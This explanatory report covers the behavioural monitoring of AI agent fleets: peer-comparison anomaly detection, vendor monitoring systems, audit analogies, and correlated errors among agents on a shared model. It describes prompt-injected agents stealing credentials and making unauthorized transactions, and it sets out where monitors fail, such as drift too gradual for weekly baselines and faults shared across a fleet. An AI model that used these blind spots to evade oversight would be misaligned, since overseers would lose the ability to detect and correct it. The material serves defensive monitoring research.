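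If *TrajAD* makes errors equally often on normal and faulty sessions, it flags about 17% of normal ones. At a prevalence of 0.1%, less than 1% of its alerts would then be correct. But it is intended to send an agent back to the step before an error to try again, so a false alarm makes the agent repeat a step rather than taking ten minutes of a reviewer's time. Ordinary mistakes are also far more common than hijacks, so the prevalence would be higher.

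### Nearest-neighbour scores on agent traces

Few published tests apply k-nearest-neighbour or LOF scoring to agent traces. *MAADBench* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) includes both in a comparison of 25 detection methods. In this benchmark, groups of AI agents work through escape rooms by choosing puzzles, finding clues, solving mathematical or coding problems and using tools. Software generates the puzzles and their answers, so it can mark every action as correct or anomalous without human labels. The comparison used 17,180 actions by agents running on five models, and 19.7% of the actions were anomalous.

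Ma and colleagues found that, among the methods that used no labels, only language models that judged the actions without examples gave a meaningful signal, with an AUROC of just 0.54 to 0.60. Neither the k-nearest-neighbour distance nor LOF gave a meaningful signal.

Labels made a large difference. With labels for 5% of the anomalies, the best methods reached 0.80, and the best fully supervised classifier reached 0.88. Ma and colleagues put the gap between the best unsupervised and the best fully supervised method at about 0.28, compared with about 0.20 on the ordinary tabular data in *ADBench*. Verdicts from the retailer's reviewers may therefore help even more with agent traces than with ordinary tables.

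The result is evidence against applying LOF to raw agent logs to find mistakes, but it is weaker evidence about finding misuse through peer comparison. A wrong answer to a mathematical problem can have the same length, format and vocabulary as a right one, so it may lie within a dense group of correct answers. An agent that reads sixty customer records leaves a more visible trace. Almost one action in five in the benchmark is also anomalous, which violates the assumption that bad behaviour is rare and means that similar errors can mask one another.

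*TripletAD* (2026) indirectly supports choosing peers carefully. Its detector learns from a small number of labels to find the step at which an agent's task failed. The paper applies it to 1,210 traces from agents doing simulated household tasks and agents answering questions about videos. Every method compared was less accurate on the household tasks when trained on both kinds of agent than when trained on those tasks alone.

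The benchmark from Ma and colleagues also shows how much an error's rate can depend on the model. DeepSeek-R1 failed 54% of the steps where an agent must pick out a clue, apparently because its output was badly formatted, while the other four models each failed fewer than 3%. About 12% of these steps would be failures in a pool with equal numbers from all five models, but failures would outnumber correct steps in a fleet that ran only on DeepSeek-R1.

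## How auditors use peer comparison, in other fields and for AI agents

Auditors of hospitals and public spending use outlier scores to decide which cases to read first, and then find out for themselves what happened.

### The audit procedure

An audit of the refund agents begins by scoring every session in the chosen period, including those nobody has complained about. The auditor should decide on the records, peer groups and period before looking at any scores. Otherwise, the auditor could easily keep changing the groups until a suspected agent stands out or no longer does.

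The auditor then ranks the sessions by score. It is better to group the high-scoring sessions by agent and probable cause and read two or three from each group than to read straight down the list, because repeated examples of one fault can waste most of the reviewers' time. Each of the thirty agents handles about 333 of the 10,000 weekly sessions, so the agent with the faulty search tool could account for all 60 sessions that two reviewers have time to read.

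For each session, a reviewer needs the trace, the assignment, the features on which the session differs most from its neighbours, and a few neighbouring sessions for comparison. Reviewers should also read a random sample from the rest of the list, without knowing which sessions scored highly, so that they are less likely to judge a session harshly because of its rank.

The verdict should include a reason, because different reasons call for different changes.

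| What the reviewer finds | What the retailer changes |
|---|---|
| All sixty accounts belong to one wholesaler. | It compares the session with other wholesale sessions. |
| A search on a surname returned every customer with that name. | It repairs the tool and removes the affected sessions from the baseline. |
| A customer's message told the agent to collect addresses. | It traces the addresses and keeps the session as a labelled example of an attack. |
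| The log doesn't contain the arguments of the searches. | It records the verdict as undecided and starts logging arguments. |

Adjusting the peer groups is the riskiest of these changes. If the retailer puts the wholesaler's agent in a group of its own, a peer comparison can never flag that agent again. Before adopting new groups, the auditor can rescore old sessions with them and check that confirmed cases of misuse still rank near the top. It also helps if someone other than the agent's owner approves the change, since the owner benefits from fewer alerts.

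### Hospitals compared with similar hospitals

The hospital study by Shekhar and colleagues covers 11.2 million Medicare-funded hospital stays in 2017. Medicare, the US public insurer for older and disabled people, pays a fixed amount for each stay, based on a billing code that reflects the patient's diagnosis and treatment. A hospital that makes its patients look sicker than they are can therefore collect more money for the same care.

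Shekhar and colleagues choose a hospital's peers by the mix of body systems it treats (heart, digestion and so on) and, separately, by its patients' chronic conditions. They avoid exact billing codes because the hospital may have manipulated them. This follows the rule that the features used to choose peers should not depend on the behaviour being tested, although the hospital's codes still influence the broad categories somewhat.

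Each description is a list of shares that add up to 1. The distance between two lists v and w is the Hellinger distance,

d(v, w) = (1/√2) · √(Σ (√vᵢ − √wᵢ)²),

which runs from 0 for identical lists to 1 for lists with nothing in common. Two hospitals are peers if their similarity, 1 − d, is at least 0.8. Suppose hospital A has 50% heart patients, 30% digestive patients and 20% others. A hospital with shares of 40%, 40% and 20% has a similarity of 0.92 to A and counts as a peer. One with 10%, 30% and 60% has a similarity of 0.64 and doesn't.

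Every hospital gets its own peer group, and the groups vary in size. Shekhar and colleagues rejected a fixed number of peers because it would put dissimilar hospitals into the peer groups of unusual ones. They leave out any hospital with fewer than five peers because its score would be too noisy. This excludes the most unusual hospitals, so an auditor has to examine them in some other way.

The score is the extra money a hospital receives per stay because it uses different billing codes from its peers:

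excess = Σ cost(c) · (hospital's share of code c − peers' share of code c).

The peers' share is an average weighted toward larger and more similar hospitals. Suppose a stay for heart failure pays $9,000 with a major complication and $6,000 without one. If the peers report a complication in 40% of these stays and the hospital reports one in 70%, the excess is 0.3 × $9,000 − 0.3 × $6,000 = $900 per stay. An investigator can see from this calculation which codes to check, but not from an LOF of 3.67.

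Shekhar and colleagues combined two peer rankings, one for each description, with six rankings from other methods. Five of those methods detect odd combinations of diagnosis codes, and the sixth estimates how much a hospital's patients cost after adjusting for their medical histories. To check the combined ranking, the researchers searched US Department of Justice press releases for hospitals named in fraud cases. About one hospital in 20 was named, so a random choice of 50 would include two or three of them. The top 50 included 21, about eight times as many. Averaged over longer stretches of the ranking, the improvement over random choice was fourfold.

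Peer comparison wasn't the main reason for this result. On its own, the peer ranking did about as well as ranking hospitals by their average payment. Its advantage was that it showed why a hospital ranked highly. For one highly ranked hospital that the Department of Justice had never named, almost all the excess came from two billing codes, one for heart failure with major complications and one for joint replacement.

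The press releases are also an imperfect test. The department can't pursue every fraud, so some of the other 29 hospitals may have committed fraud without being caught. And a match doesn't confirm that the detector ranked a hospital highly for the right reasons. The top-ranked hospital had settled with the department in 2015 and 2021, but Shekhar and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence doesn't directly match the reasons for those settlements. Highly ranked hospitals also tended to have more patients, so if large hospitals attract more lawsuits, some of the improvement may come from size alone. The study gives investigators good grounds to start with the top of the list, though Shekhar and colleagues say that a high rank is not evidence of fraud.

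### Federal contracts with no known answers

Auditors often have nothing like those press releases. In *Unsupervised Outlier Detection in Audit Analytics*, Li, Kaplan and colleagues (2025) looked for suspicious contracts in the spending data of the US Department of Health and Human Services without an official list of bad ones. They used ten amounts of money to describe each contract, such as the sum committed, the sum spent and the highest possible value. They then scored the contracts with eight detectors, including the k-nearest-neighbour distance, LOF and an isolation forest.

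Li and colleagues counted as outliers the 18 contracts that their eight detectors had put in their own top fives on a first run. They then adjusted each detector's settings until it recovered as many of the 18 as possible. After tuning, the k-nearest-neighbour distance found 100% of them, LOF found 94% and the isolation forest 40%. These percentages measure how well each detector can agree with the group, but they don't measure how well it finds fraud or error. A retailer would make the same mistake if it tested a detector on sessions that an earlier version had flagged and nobody had read.

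The study is more informative about how to combine detectors. Li and colleagues averaged the eight scores for each contract and, separately, the eight ranks. The top five contracts by average score and the top five by average rank did not overlap. Averaging scores favours contracts that get extreme scores from a few detectors, while averaging ranks favours those that all the detectors rank fairly high. This is a good reason for an auditor with time for only five cases to take some from each list.

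Li and colleagues then looked up contract number 66, which had the highest average score. It was worth $96,270 and paid for administrative support and waste management. Its committed amount, current value and highest possible value were identical. Li and colleagues regard this as a warning sign because these figures normally diverge over the life of a contract, and they recommend a detailed audit. The match could also be innocent, because a small fixed-price contract with no optional extensions and full funding from the start would have identical figures too. The ten amounts don't show what kind of contract it is, so the detectors compared it with contracts of every kind. Comparing it with other small fixed-price contracts would be an easy way to test the innocent explanation.

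An officer at the body that sets accounting standards for US state and local governments told Li and colleagues that federal agencies use words such as "appropriated" and "spent" to mean different things. Her team had downloaded the whole database and eventually decided not to rely on it. Li and colleagues studied only one department, partly for this reason. A retailer that buys agents from several suppliers may have a similar problem if one supplier logs a retried call as one step and another logs it as two.

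### Unusual decisions about patients

In *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2013), Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues assumed that a treatment decision is more likely to be a mistake if doctors have rarely made it for similar patients. They used the records of 4,486 heart surgery patients at a teaching hospital near Pittsburgh to generate alerts, and asked doctors to judge them.

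They divided each patient's stay into days, starting at eight in the morning, and summarised what the hospital knew about the patient by then. For each laboratory test and each medicine, they trained a separate model on patients from 2002 to 2004 to estimate the probability of an order, given the patient's condition. The anomaly score of a decision y for a patient in condition x is

1 − P(y | x).

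If 95% of comparable patients received a medicine, omitting it for a patient produces an alert score of 0.95. To avoid alerts about brief irregularities, Hauskrecht and colleagues recalculated the score with the next day's information and kept the lower of the two. If the patient's condition changes overnight so that only 60% of comparable patients would receive the medicine, the alert score falls to 0.60.

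They also dropped models that were poor at predicting what doctors normally do. This removed 138 of the 335 models for missing tests and between a third and a half of the models for medicines. An operator of AI agents could do the same by raising no alerts about tools whose use it can't predict from the task.

The remaining models produced 4,870 candidate alerts for patients from 2005 and 2006. Fifteen doctors reviewed 222 of them, three doctors per alert, and an alert counted as useful if at least two of its three reviewers thought so.

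| Type of alert | Useful, all alerts | Useful, scores of 0.8 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test not ordered | 67 of 101 | 51 of 70 |
| Medicine continued unexpectedly | 32 of 66 | 10 of 19 |
| Medicine not given | 22 of 55 | 5 of 10 |
| Total | 121 of 222 | 66 of 99 |

The doctors found 55% of all the alerts useful, including two thirds of the strongest and 25% of the weakest. Some of this difference comes from the mix of alerts, because alerts about missing tests make up 70 of the 99 strongest and were more often useful overall. If the score were unrelated to usefulness within each type of alert, this mix would still have made about 60% of the strongest alerts useful. The score is informative but not a strong guide. In a randomly chosen pair of one useful and one useless alert, the useful one had the higher score 64% of the time.

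One useful alert concerned a patient on thyroid medicine. The hospital had ordered a week's supply, and nobody renewed the order when the patient stayed longer than expected. A false alert recommended heparin, which prevents blood clots, for a patient two days after surgery. The patient had returned to the operating theatre because of bleeding, which heparin would have made worse. The doctors had written this in their progress notes, but the model used only structured data such as test results and orders. An agent's log can have the same gap. If a manager approves an unusual refund by telephone, the log contains the refund but not the approval.

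The doctors often disagreed about whether an alert was useful. Two doctors gave the same answer for 59% to 80% of the alerts, depending on the pair. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from 0.18 to 0.60. A retailer should expect similar disagreement among people reviewing agents' sessions, so one reviewer's verdict is a weak label for training a detector.

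The 55% also depends on how Hauskrecht and colleagues chose the alerts. They favoured alerts with high scores and patients with several alerts, and the doctors reviewed past cases at their own pace, without the frequent interruptions that lead hospital staff to ignore alarms. The study also did not estimate how many mistakes raised no alert. A later intensive care study, *Data driven identification of unusual clinical actions in the ICU* (2022), estimated that a working system would raise between 0.55 and 0.95 alerts per patient per day, or 11 to 19 alerts a day on a ward with twenty patients.

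More recent systems have done better in similar reviews. *Machine learning for medication error detection*, a scoping review, includes a detector of unusual prescriptions. Evaluators tested it on new prescriptions as they came in, and judged 85% of its alerts clinically valid and 80% clinically useful. The studies use different patients and different standards of usefulness, so better detection may not explain the whole gap between 55% and 80%. Still, they are evidence that comparison with similar cases can find mistakes that experts care about, at least where experts largely agree on good practice.

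### What vendors offer for AI agents

Google, Amazon and an independent author have each described a way to monitor AI agents by their behaviour. The descriptions cover what the systems are supposed to do but include no measured detection or false-alarm rates.

Google's Agent Anomaly Detection was in private preview in September 2026 for agents built with Google's development kit and running on its cloud platform. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, lightweight statistical and machine-learning models first scan the logs for outliers. A language model then reads the flagged sessions and gives a verdict with an explanation. If necessary, a third stage examines individual tool calls and their arguments. This process resembles the audit procedure, with a language model as the first reviewer.

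Help Net Security's *Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes an example. A user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent calls its list_inventory tool repeatedly, starting further down the list each time, until it has retrieved the whole catalogue. The session contains no errors or explicit policy violations. The system's first stage flags it for the number and repetition of calls. The language model then processes the exchange and classifies it as systematic copying of the catalogue. The system reports "Resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of 95%, and recommends limiting or blocking the user's access to the tool.

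That 95% is the system's own estimate for one illustrative case. It would measure performance only if somebody had checked that about 95 of every 100 such findings were correct. The verdict also depends on who the user is, which a reviewer would want to know before blocking anyone, since a warehouse manager preparing the annual stocktake could leave the same trace.

The first stage makes the system affordable, but it also limits what the language model can find. Suppose the retailer has 100,000 sessions, of which 100 are bad, and the first stage flags 70% of the bad sessions and 2% of the good ones. The language model then reads only 2,068 sessions. If it confirms 90% of the bad sessions it reads and wrongly confirms 5% of the good ones, the system reports 63 bad sessions and about 100 good ones. Its precision is 39%, compared with about 3% for the first stage alone. But the other 30 bad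 sessions have ordinary statistics and never reach the language model, so a better model would not catch them.

Google analyses sessions outside the live path, so the check doesn't delay the agent, but the first harmful call may already have gone through. An operator can have its application look up the findings and block later calls when severity and probability exceed chosen levels. Google is also working on letting customers write their own detectors in plain language and test them on past traffic, which would help with the adjustment step of an audit.

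AWS, Amazon's cloud division, explains how to build such a system from its existing services. Its guidance, *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, recommends a baseline for each agent, with measurements that suit its job. For a customer-support agent, these might be how many emails it sends and how often it retrieves data across customers. For a coding agent, they might be the commands it executes. When an anomaly is severe enough, software saves the agent's memory and open sessions, then withdraws its credentials, then warns other systems that depend on it. The order matters because an investigator needs the evidence, and an agent that keeps its credentials can start again. More than one person should have to approve putting the agent back to work.

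AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* suggests building the baseline from two to four weeks of data and updating it regularly, weekly for agents that change often. It also suggests sending anomalies in speed or error rates to automated investigation, anomalies in behaviour to human reviewers, and anything relevant to security straight to incident responders.

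This design compares each agent mainly with its own past, so it would miss the refund agent that has had a faulty search tool since its first day. Weekly updates may also hide slow changes. An agent that reads 5% more records per request each week may never look unusual compared with the week before, yet it will go from 3 records per request to 38 within a year.

*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026) addresses both problems. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. It has one author, from the company CyberSecAI, and no status as a standard. Internet-Drafts expire after six months at most, and this one's expiry date was 17 October 2026.

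Sharif proposes two baselines, one covering the last 24 hours and one about 90 days, and requires comparison with both. The agent whose reads grow by 5% a week would be about 38% above its average for the previous 13 weeks, which is easier to notice than 5%. A large gap between the short and long baselines is itself a reason for an alert, because an attacker may be shifting the agent's behaviour gradually.

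In AEBA, an authority that the operator trusts cryptographically signs a statement of each peer group's purpose, members and validity dates. This stops a hijacked agent from choosing its own peers, but the retailer can still sign a list that puts the wholesaler's agent in the wrong group.

In Sharif's worked example, an attacker makes a shopping agent send repeated $5,000 payments to a new recipient, when its usual payments are around $40. The agent also acts about four times as fast as normal. The example shows how the parts of the score fit together, but any reasonable detector would catch this attack, and the draft contains no experiment. Sharif concedes that AEBA can't detect malicious behaviour that always stays within the baseline.

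### How well firms say they are doing

Some of the published information on how such monitoring works in practice comes from a vendor, Abnormal AI. Its survey, mentioned earlier, covered 525 security professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees and appeared in the company's 2026 State of Behavioral Security Report, published in November. IT Brew reports that 43.6% of respondents had difficulty defining normal behaviour for AI agents. Yet 87% said behavioural baselining was mostly or fully in operation at their organisation.

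The baselines' coverage helps reconcile the two answers. According to Help Net Security, 76.2% of respondents had baselines for user sign-ins, but only about half had them for AI agents. Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, told IT Brew that many organisations lack a good inventory of their agents and have not decided who is responsible for each one. An operator needs to know which agents it has before it can put them into peer groups.

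Just over half the respondents said that it usually takes at least four hours to investigate and resolve an anomaly of any kind. In four hours, one of the retailer's agents would handle about eight more requests if it worked around the clock. This delay is a reason to contain an agent early when the possible harm is serious. But the survey records what people say about their own organisations, and Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in the finding that firms need help. The survey also gives no detection rate, so it doesn't fill the gap left by Google, AWS and Sharif.

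### Separate decisions

The hospital and clinical studies benefit from having different people make the decisions being compared, an advantage that a fleet of agents may lack. Different staff choose the billing codes at each hospital, and different doctors treat each patient. If one hospital starts to exaggerate its patients' illnesses, its peers don't automatically do the same, so their records remain a useful standard.

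Even among hospitals and doctors, decisions are not fully independent. All the hospitals face the same payment rules, and if most of them exaggerated, the exaggeration would look normal. The records in the study by Hauskrecht and colleagues come from a single hospital, so a mistake all its doctors made would have raised no alert. But a habit has to spread from person to person, and some people don't adopt it.

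Sharif relies on this kind of separation when he describes the peer group as an independent reference that an attacker can't shift by corrupting one agent. That is reasonable if the attacker changes one agent's instructions or data, but not if the change is in the model that all thirty refund agents run on, because the peer average then shifts with the agents' behavior.

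## What changes when the peers run on the same model

When all the peers run on the same model, simple algebra is enough to work out which faults become easier to find and which stay hidden.

### The shared part cancels

Suppose the retailer now runs fifty refund agents on one model and counts the customer records that each agent reads per ten requests. Write agent i's count as

xᵢ = m + c + eᵢ.

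The *common mean*, m, is the expected count for refund agents in general, averaged over the models and conditions the retailer might have had. The *shared component*, c, is how far agents on this model depart from m, and is the same for the whole fleet. The *individual component*, eᵢ, is how far agent i departs from m + c. If m = 30, c = 2 and eᵢ = −1, the agent reads 31 records per ten requests.

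Assume that the individual components are independent of one another, average zero and have variance s². A peer comparison subtracts the average of the other n − 1 agents from agent i's count:

xᵢ − x̄₋ᵢ = (m + c + eᵢ) − (m + c + ē₋ᵢ) = eᵢ − ē₋ᵢ.

Both m and c cancel, whatever their values. The agent's own component contributes a variance of s² to the difference, and the average of the others contributes s²/(n − 1), so the total is

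s² + s²/(n − 1) = s² · n/(n − 1).

Suppose the individual standard deviation is 1 and the shared one is 3. The shared standard deviation describes how much c would vary if the retailer had picked another model, version or month. With fifty agents, the difference has a standard deviation of √(50/49) ≈ 1.01. If one agent starts reading 4 extra records per ten requests, it scores z = 4/1.01 = 3.96. If the counts follow a normal distribution, an ordinary agent scores that high about once in 27,000 comparisons.

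If the fifty agents instead ran on fifty unrelated models and each count had the same total variance, 9 + 1 = 10, only m would cancel. The difference would have a standard deviation of √(10 · 50/49) ≈ 3.19, and the same 4 extra records would score only 1.25. About one ordinary agent in ten scores higher than that. Running on one model therefore makes the comparison far more sensitive to a fault in a single agent.

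The subtraction also removes any sensitivity to a fault that all the agents share. If every agent begins to read one extra record per request, both sides of the subtraction rise by 10 over ten requests and z stays at 0. The spread among the agents doesn't change either, so an analyst who estimates s from the fleet won't notice the fault. Collecting more data from the same agents doesn't help, because the analyst can learn only the sum m + c from their counts. A sum of 40 could mean that refunds require 40 reads, or that they require 30 and the model makes 10 unnecessary ones.

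Many faults affect some agents but not others. If k of the n agents read δ extra records, the difference rises by δ(n − k)/(n − 1) for a faulty agent and falls by δk/(n − 1) for an ordinary one. The table gives the scores for δ = 10 and n = 50, assuming the retailer knows from a quieter period that s = 1.

| Faulty agents | Score of a faulty agent | Score of an ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.90 | −0.20 |
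| 10 | 8.08 | −2.02 |
| 25 | 5.05 | −5.05 |
| 40 | 2.02 | −8.08 |
| 49 | 0.20 | −9.90 |
| 50 | 0 | none left |

If 49 of 50 agents share a fault, the detector flags the one that works properly. A reviewer who opened that agent's trace might, with luck, discover the fault by asking why it reads so few records. If all 50 agents have the fault, even that clue is gone. This is masking across the whole fleet, and a larger k in a nearest-neighbour score can't fix it because every neighbour has the fault.

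### Causes that reach one agent and causes that reach them all

Whether peer comparison can find a fault depends on how many agents its cause reaches. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety and security, describes how a hidden instruction can lead an agent to steal credentials and then make unauthorized transactions. If only one of 50 refund agents reads such an instruction, it stands out because the other 49 carry on as before. The survey also warns that an agent that learns from its own results may treat bad outcomes as evidence. An agent whose memory was corrupted this way would drift from its peers, and the gap would last longer than a single bad session.

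A tendency the model acquired in training affects every agent from its first day, while a model update affects them all from a particular date. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 tools for agents, raises the concern that an alignment failure in a popular model would reach everything built on it, and that one problematic update could cause correlated failures across many organisations. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, use the economist's distinction between idiosyncratic risk, which affects one firm and averages out in a large portfolio, and systematic risk, which doesn't average out. They treat a bad update or a tampered software component as a common shock to a fleet of agents. Their monograph is preliminary and its numbers are illustrative, but the problem it describes has the same structure as the refund example.

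A trigger that all agents encounter can be harder to find than an update, because the behaviour appears only when the trigger does. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in a simulated stock market. AI traders received an estimate of a share's fair value and eight comments, all claiming that the estimate was 25–30% too high. In markets made up entirely of AI traders, every order pushed the price towards the share's true value when the commentary was mixed or neutral. With the false commentary, that proportion fell to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Average pricing errors reached five to seven times those of a market of random traders. A supervisor who compared each trader with the others would have found few outliers, since they were all reading the same comments.

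The kind of cause doesn't settle which component it changes. Most of the causes in this report's running example can do either.

| Cause | Changes one agent when | Changes every agent when |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | a customer puts it in a single message | somebody inserts it into the returns policy |
| False memory | each agent keeps its own notes | all agents read from one shared store |
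| Faulty tool | the retailer misconfigures one agent's search | the supplier changes the search service |
| New model version | the retailer moves one agent to it | the provider replaces the old version |

It is uncertain how often peers share faults in practice. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, agents with the same base model or tools may fail together, but evidence from deployed systems remains limited.

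### How many independent peers a fleet is worth

Averaging the counts of fifty agents nearly cancels their individual components but leaves the component c that they share. The average therefore lies within about 0.14 of m + c, but as an estimate of m it is hardly better than a single agent's count.

To put a number on this, take N agents whose counts each have variance σ² and whose pairwise correlation is ρ. The variance of their average is

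σ² · (1 + (N − 1)ρ) / N.

For independent agents, ρ is 0 and the variance is σ²/N. The *effective number of independent peers* is the number of independent agents whose average would be equally reliable:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

In the refund fleet, 9 of the 10 units of variance are shared, so ρ = 0.9 and N_eff = 50/45.1 ≈ 1.1. Adding agents barely helps, because N_eff can never exceed 1/ρ. The formula comes from survey sampling and assumes that every pair of agents has the same correlation. It applies to the search for common faults, but all 49 peers are useful when the retailer is looking for one deviant agent.

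Ross and colleagues further divide the shared part into a component common to agents in the same model family and a component from their surroundings that affects every family. Suppose that 6 of the 9 shared units come from the model and 3 from the retailer's policy, tools and customers. Two agents on unrelated models would then have a correlation of 3/10 = 0.3, and fifty agents, each on a different unrelated model, would be equivalent to 50/15.7 ≈ 3.2 independent peers. That is more than 1.1 but still far below fifty, because a change in the returns policy, for example, would still affect them all.

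### Measured correlations

The values of ρ so far are invented. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) reports measured values, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. Each question offered one correct and one incorrect answer. The researchers ran four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GLM-4 9B) several times each on sets of 50 questions and recorded which answers were wrong. The runs were separate, so no agent could copy another.

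The correlation between errors in two runs of the same model averaged 0.679, ranging from 0.588 for Llama to 0.833 for Mistral. Ten agents on one model therefore count as about 1.4 independent ones. Between different models the correlation was 0.396, so ten agents on different models count as about 2.2. In a separate test, Begin and colleagues let Llama agents trade on the answers in a simulated prediction market. As the number of agents increased from 5 to 40, the effective number of independent agents stayed between 1.41 and 1.48, and the market was no more accurate than one agent.

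Some of the correlation comes from preference optimization, a stage of training that teaches a model to favour the answers that raters preferred. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the Tulu 3 model before and after this stage. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter model. Accuracy rose too, so a developer has good reason to keep this stage, and an operator who buys the better model may get a more uniform fleet.

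*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, compared different models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. The Hugging Face leaderboard had 349 models and 12,032 questions, and Helm had 71 models and 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the study measured how often both chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. Pairs agreed 60% of the time on Helm, where random choice among the wrong answers would give 33%, and 42.3% of the time on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where it would give 12.7%.

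Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, a task closer to office work. They compared the ratings with human labels for 450 of the 1,800 résumé-job pairs. The errors of two models of average accuracy from different companies had a correlation of about 0.65.

On the leaderboards, models from the same company were more likely to agree on a wrong answer, as were more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer in 99.87% of the cases where both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking the two. A retailer that buys agents from two suppliers therefore can't assume it has two independent standards just because the suppliers' names differ. These agreement rates shouldn't be used as ρ in the formula for N_eff, because they only measure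 how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, and ρ also depends on how often both are wrong.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found a higher correlation between models than Begin and colleagues found within them. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known, and calculated an average error correlation of 0.77. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models. Two forecasters who independently gave every event a probability of around 50% would therefore have highly correlated errors, because both would be too low whenever the event happened and too high whenever it didn't. The figure shows that adding a second provider gives little protection against surprises, but it overstates how similar the models' forecasts are.

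### From answers to actions

All these studies measure errors in answers or ratings, not tool actions. A model's copies might share misconceptions about history but differ in how many customer records they open, or the reverse.

Ross and colleagues come closer, because their models had to decide how many shares to buy or sell. Seven models each responded to 64 market scenarios. Ross and colleagues removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and value, then correlated the remainders across models. Averaging more models together could not reduce the variance of the remainder below 0.010, compared with 0.021 for a single model, so roughly half the variance was shared. More capable models were more alike, while coming from the same company made no significant difference. However, the 21 pairs come from only seven models, so one unusual model affects six pairs, and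 the result needs repeating with more models.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) provides the closest evidence on tool calls. It tested six models on 19 office tasks, such as finding a contact, scheduling a meeting and valuing stock. Each model did each task ten times, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same input. On a scale where 1 means identical, two runs of the same model on the same task averaged 0.87 for similarity in the sequence of tools they used and 0.69 for similarity in the arguments they passed. Agents on the same model therefore tend to follow the same procedure but vary the details.

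Runs can be similar without sharing errors. If a task leaves little choice of tools, competent agents will all use the same ones, and Yagubyan's similarity scores, which compare runs of a single model, don't separate the model's influence from the task's. In Yagubyan's results, combinations of model and task with consistent tool sequences succeeded in 90.2% of runs, compared with 61.2% for less consistent combinations, while consistency in the arguments had no clear relation to success. This suggests that a strange sequence is a better sign of a failed task than a strange argument. This may not hold for misuse, because the agent that searched for a surname and received sixty customers' records used the tools in an ordinary order.

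### Exchangeable without being independent

Conformal p-values require exchangeable records but not independent ones. The counts in the refund fleet are exchangeable even though any two agents' counts have a correlation of 0.9. Swapping two agents doesn't change the joint distribution, because both have the same c and their individual components are drawn from the same distribution.

The guarantee on false alarms therefore still holds. If the retailer ranks one agent against its 49 peers, the lowest possible p-value is 1/50 = 0.02. An ordinary agent has a 2% chance of getting it whatever the value of c, because adding, say, 10 to every count doesn't change the ranking. If the retailer tests all fifty agents and there are no ties, exactly one gets p = 0.02, both on a quiet day and on the day after a harmful update. Only someone who read the flagged trace would have a chance of noticing what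 the update had done wrong.

Bruno de Finetti showed that an infinite sequence of exchangeable records behaves as if someone had first drawn a hidden quantity at random and then drawn each record independently, given that quantity. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) mentions theorems of this type in its discussion of agreement between models. For the fleet, the hidden quantity is c. Comparing the agents with one another holds c fixed, so it tests only what varies around c.

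A model update breaks exchangeability with an older baseline, just as a new returns policy does. Suppose the update raises c by 3 and the retailer ranks this week's agents against a large baseline from last month. About 83% of the agents will land in the top 2% of that baseline. The resulting alerts are false as reports about individual agents, but together they are strong evidence that something has changed for all the agents. If the retailer refreshes the baseline with post-update sessions to bring the alert rate back down, it discards that evidence.

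### How much agreement is too much

Any claim that models agree too much needs a *null model*, an account of how often the agents would agree if they were independent. Jo and colleagues object to such claims because analysts can reasonably choose different null models. Nikhil Garg, one of Jo's two co-authors, also co-wrote *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*.

If two models each answer 70% of questions correctly, their errors are independent, and every question is equally hard, they will both be right on 49% of questions and both wrong on 9%, so they will match on 58%. But suppose half the questions are easy, with a 95% success rate, and half are hard, with 45%. Each model still averages 70%, but independent models would now match on 90.5% of the easy questions and 50.5% of the hard ones, or 70.5% overall. An analyst who ignored difficulty would report 12.5 percentage points of excess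 agreement between two unrelated models.

Jo and colleagues tested how much this matters with data from the same two leaderboards. They found strong excess correlation when their null models accounted only for the models' ability. When they also estimated the difficulty of each question, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative. They also proved that a flexible enough null model can explain any pattern of agreement by treating the models' answers as independent given some hidden factors, so an analyst can't determine from the data alone how much agreement to explain away.

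This doesn't mean that the models are independent. The method estimates difficulty from the models in the sample. When Jo and colleagues included only OpenAI's models, the correlations looked like noise, because the method labelled the questions those models all got wrong as hard. The correlations reappeared when the sample also included other companies' models, which answered some of the "hard" questions correctly. On the more varied Hugging Face leaderboard, models also fell into two clusters that matched who had built them rather than which subjects they were good at. Jo and colleagues conclude that there is some real monoculture there.

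Copies of one model are an extreme case of this problem. When they run separately with the same prompt, their answers to any given question are independent, because each run is sampled separately. The correlation of 0.679 arises entirely because the model nearly always gets some questions right and nearly always gets others wrong. The copies' answers alone can't show whether the questions it gets wrong are difficult or are the model's blind spots, just as the refund agents' counts can't separate m from c.

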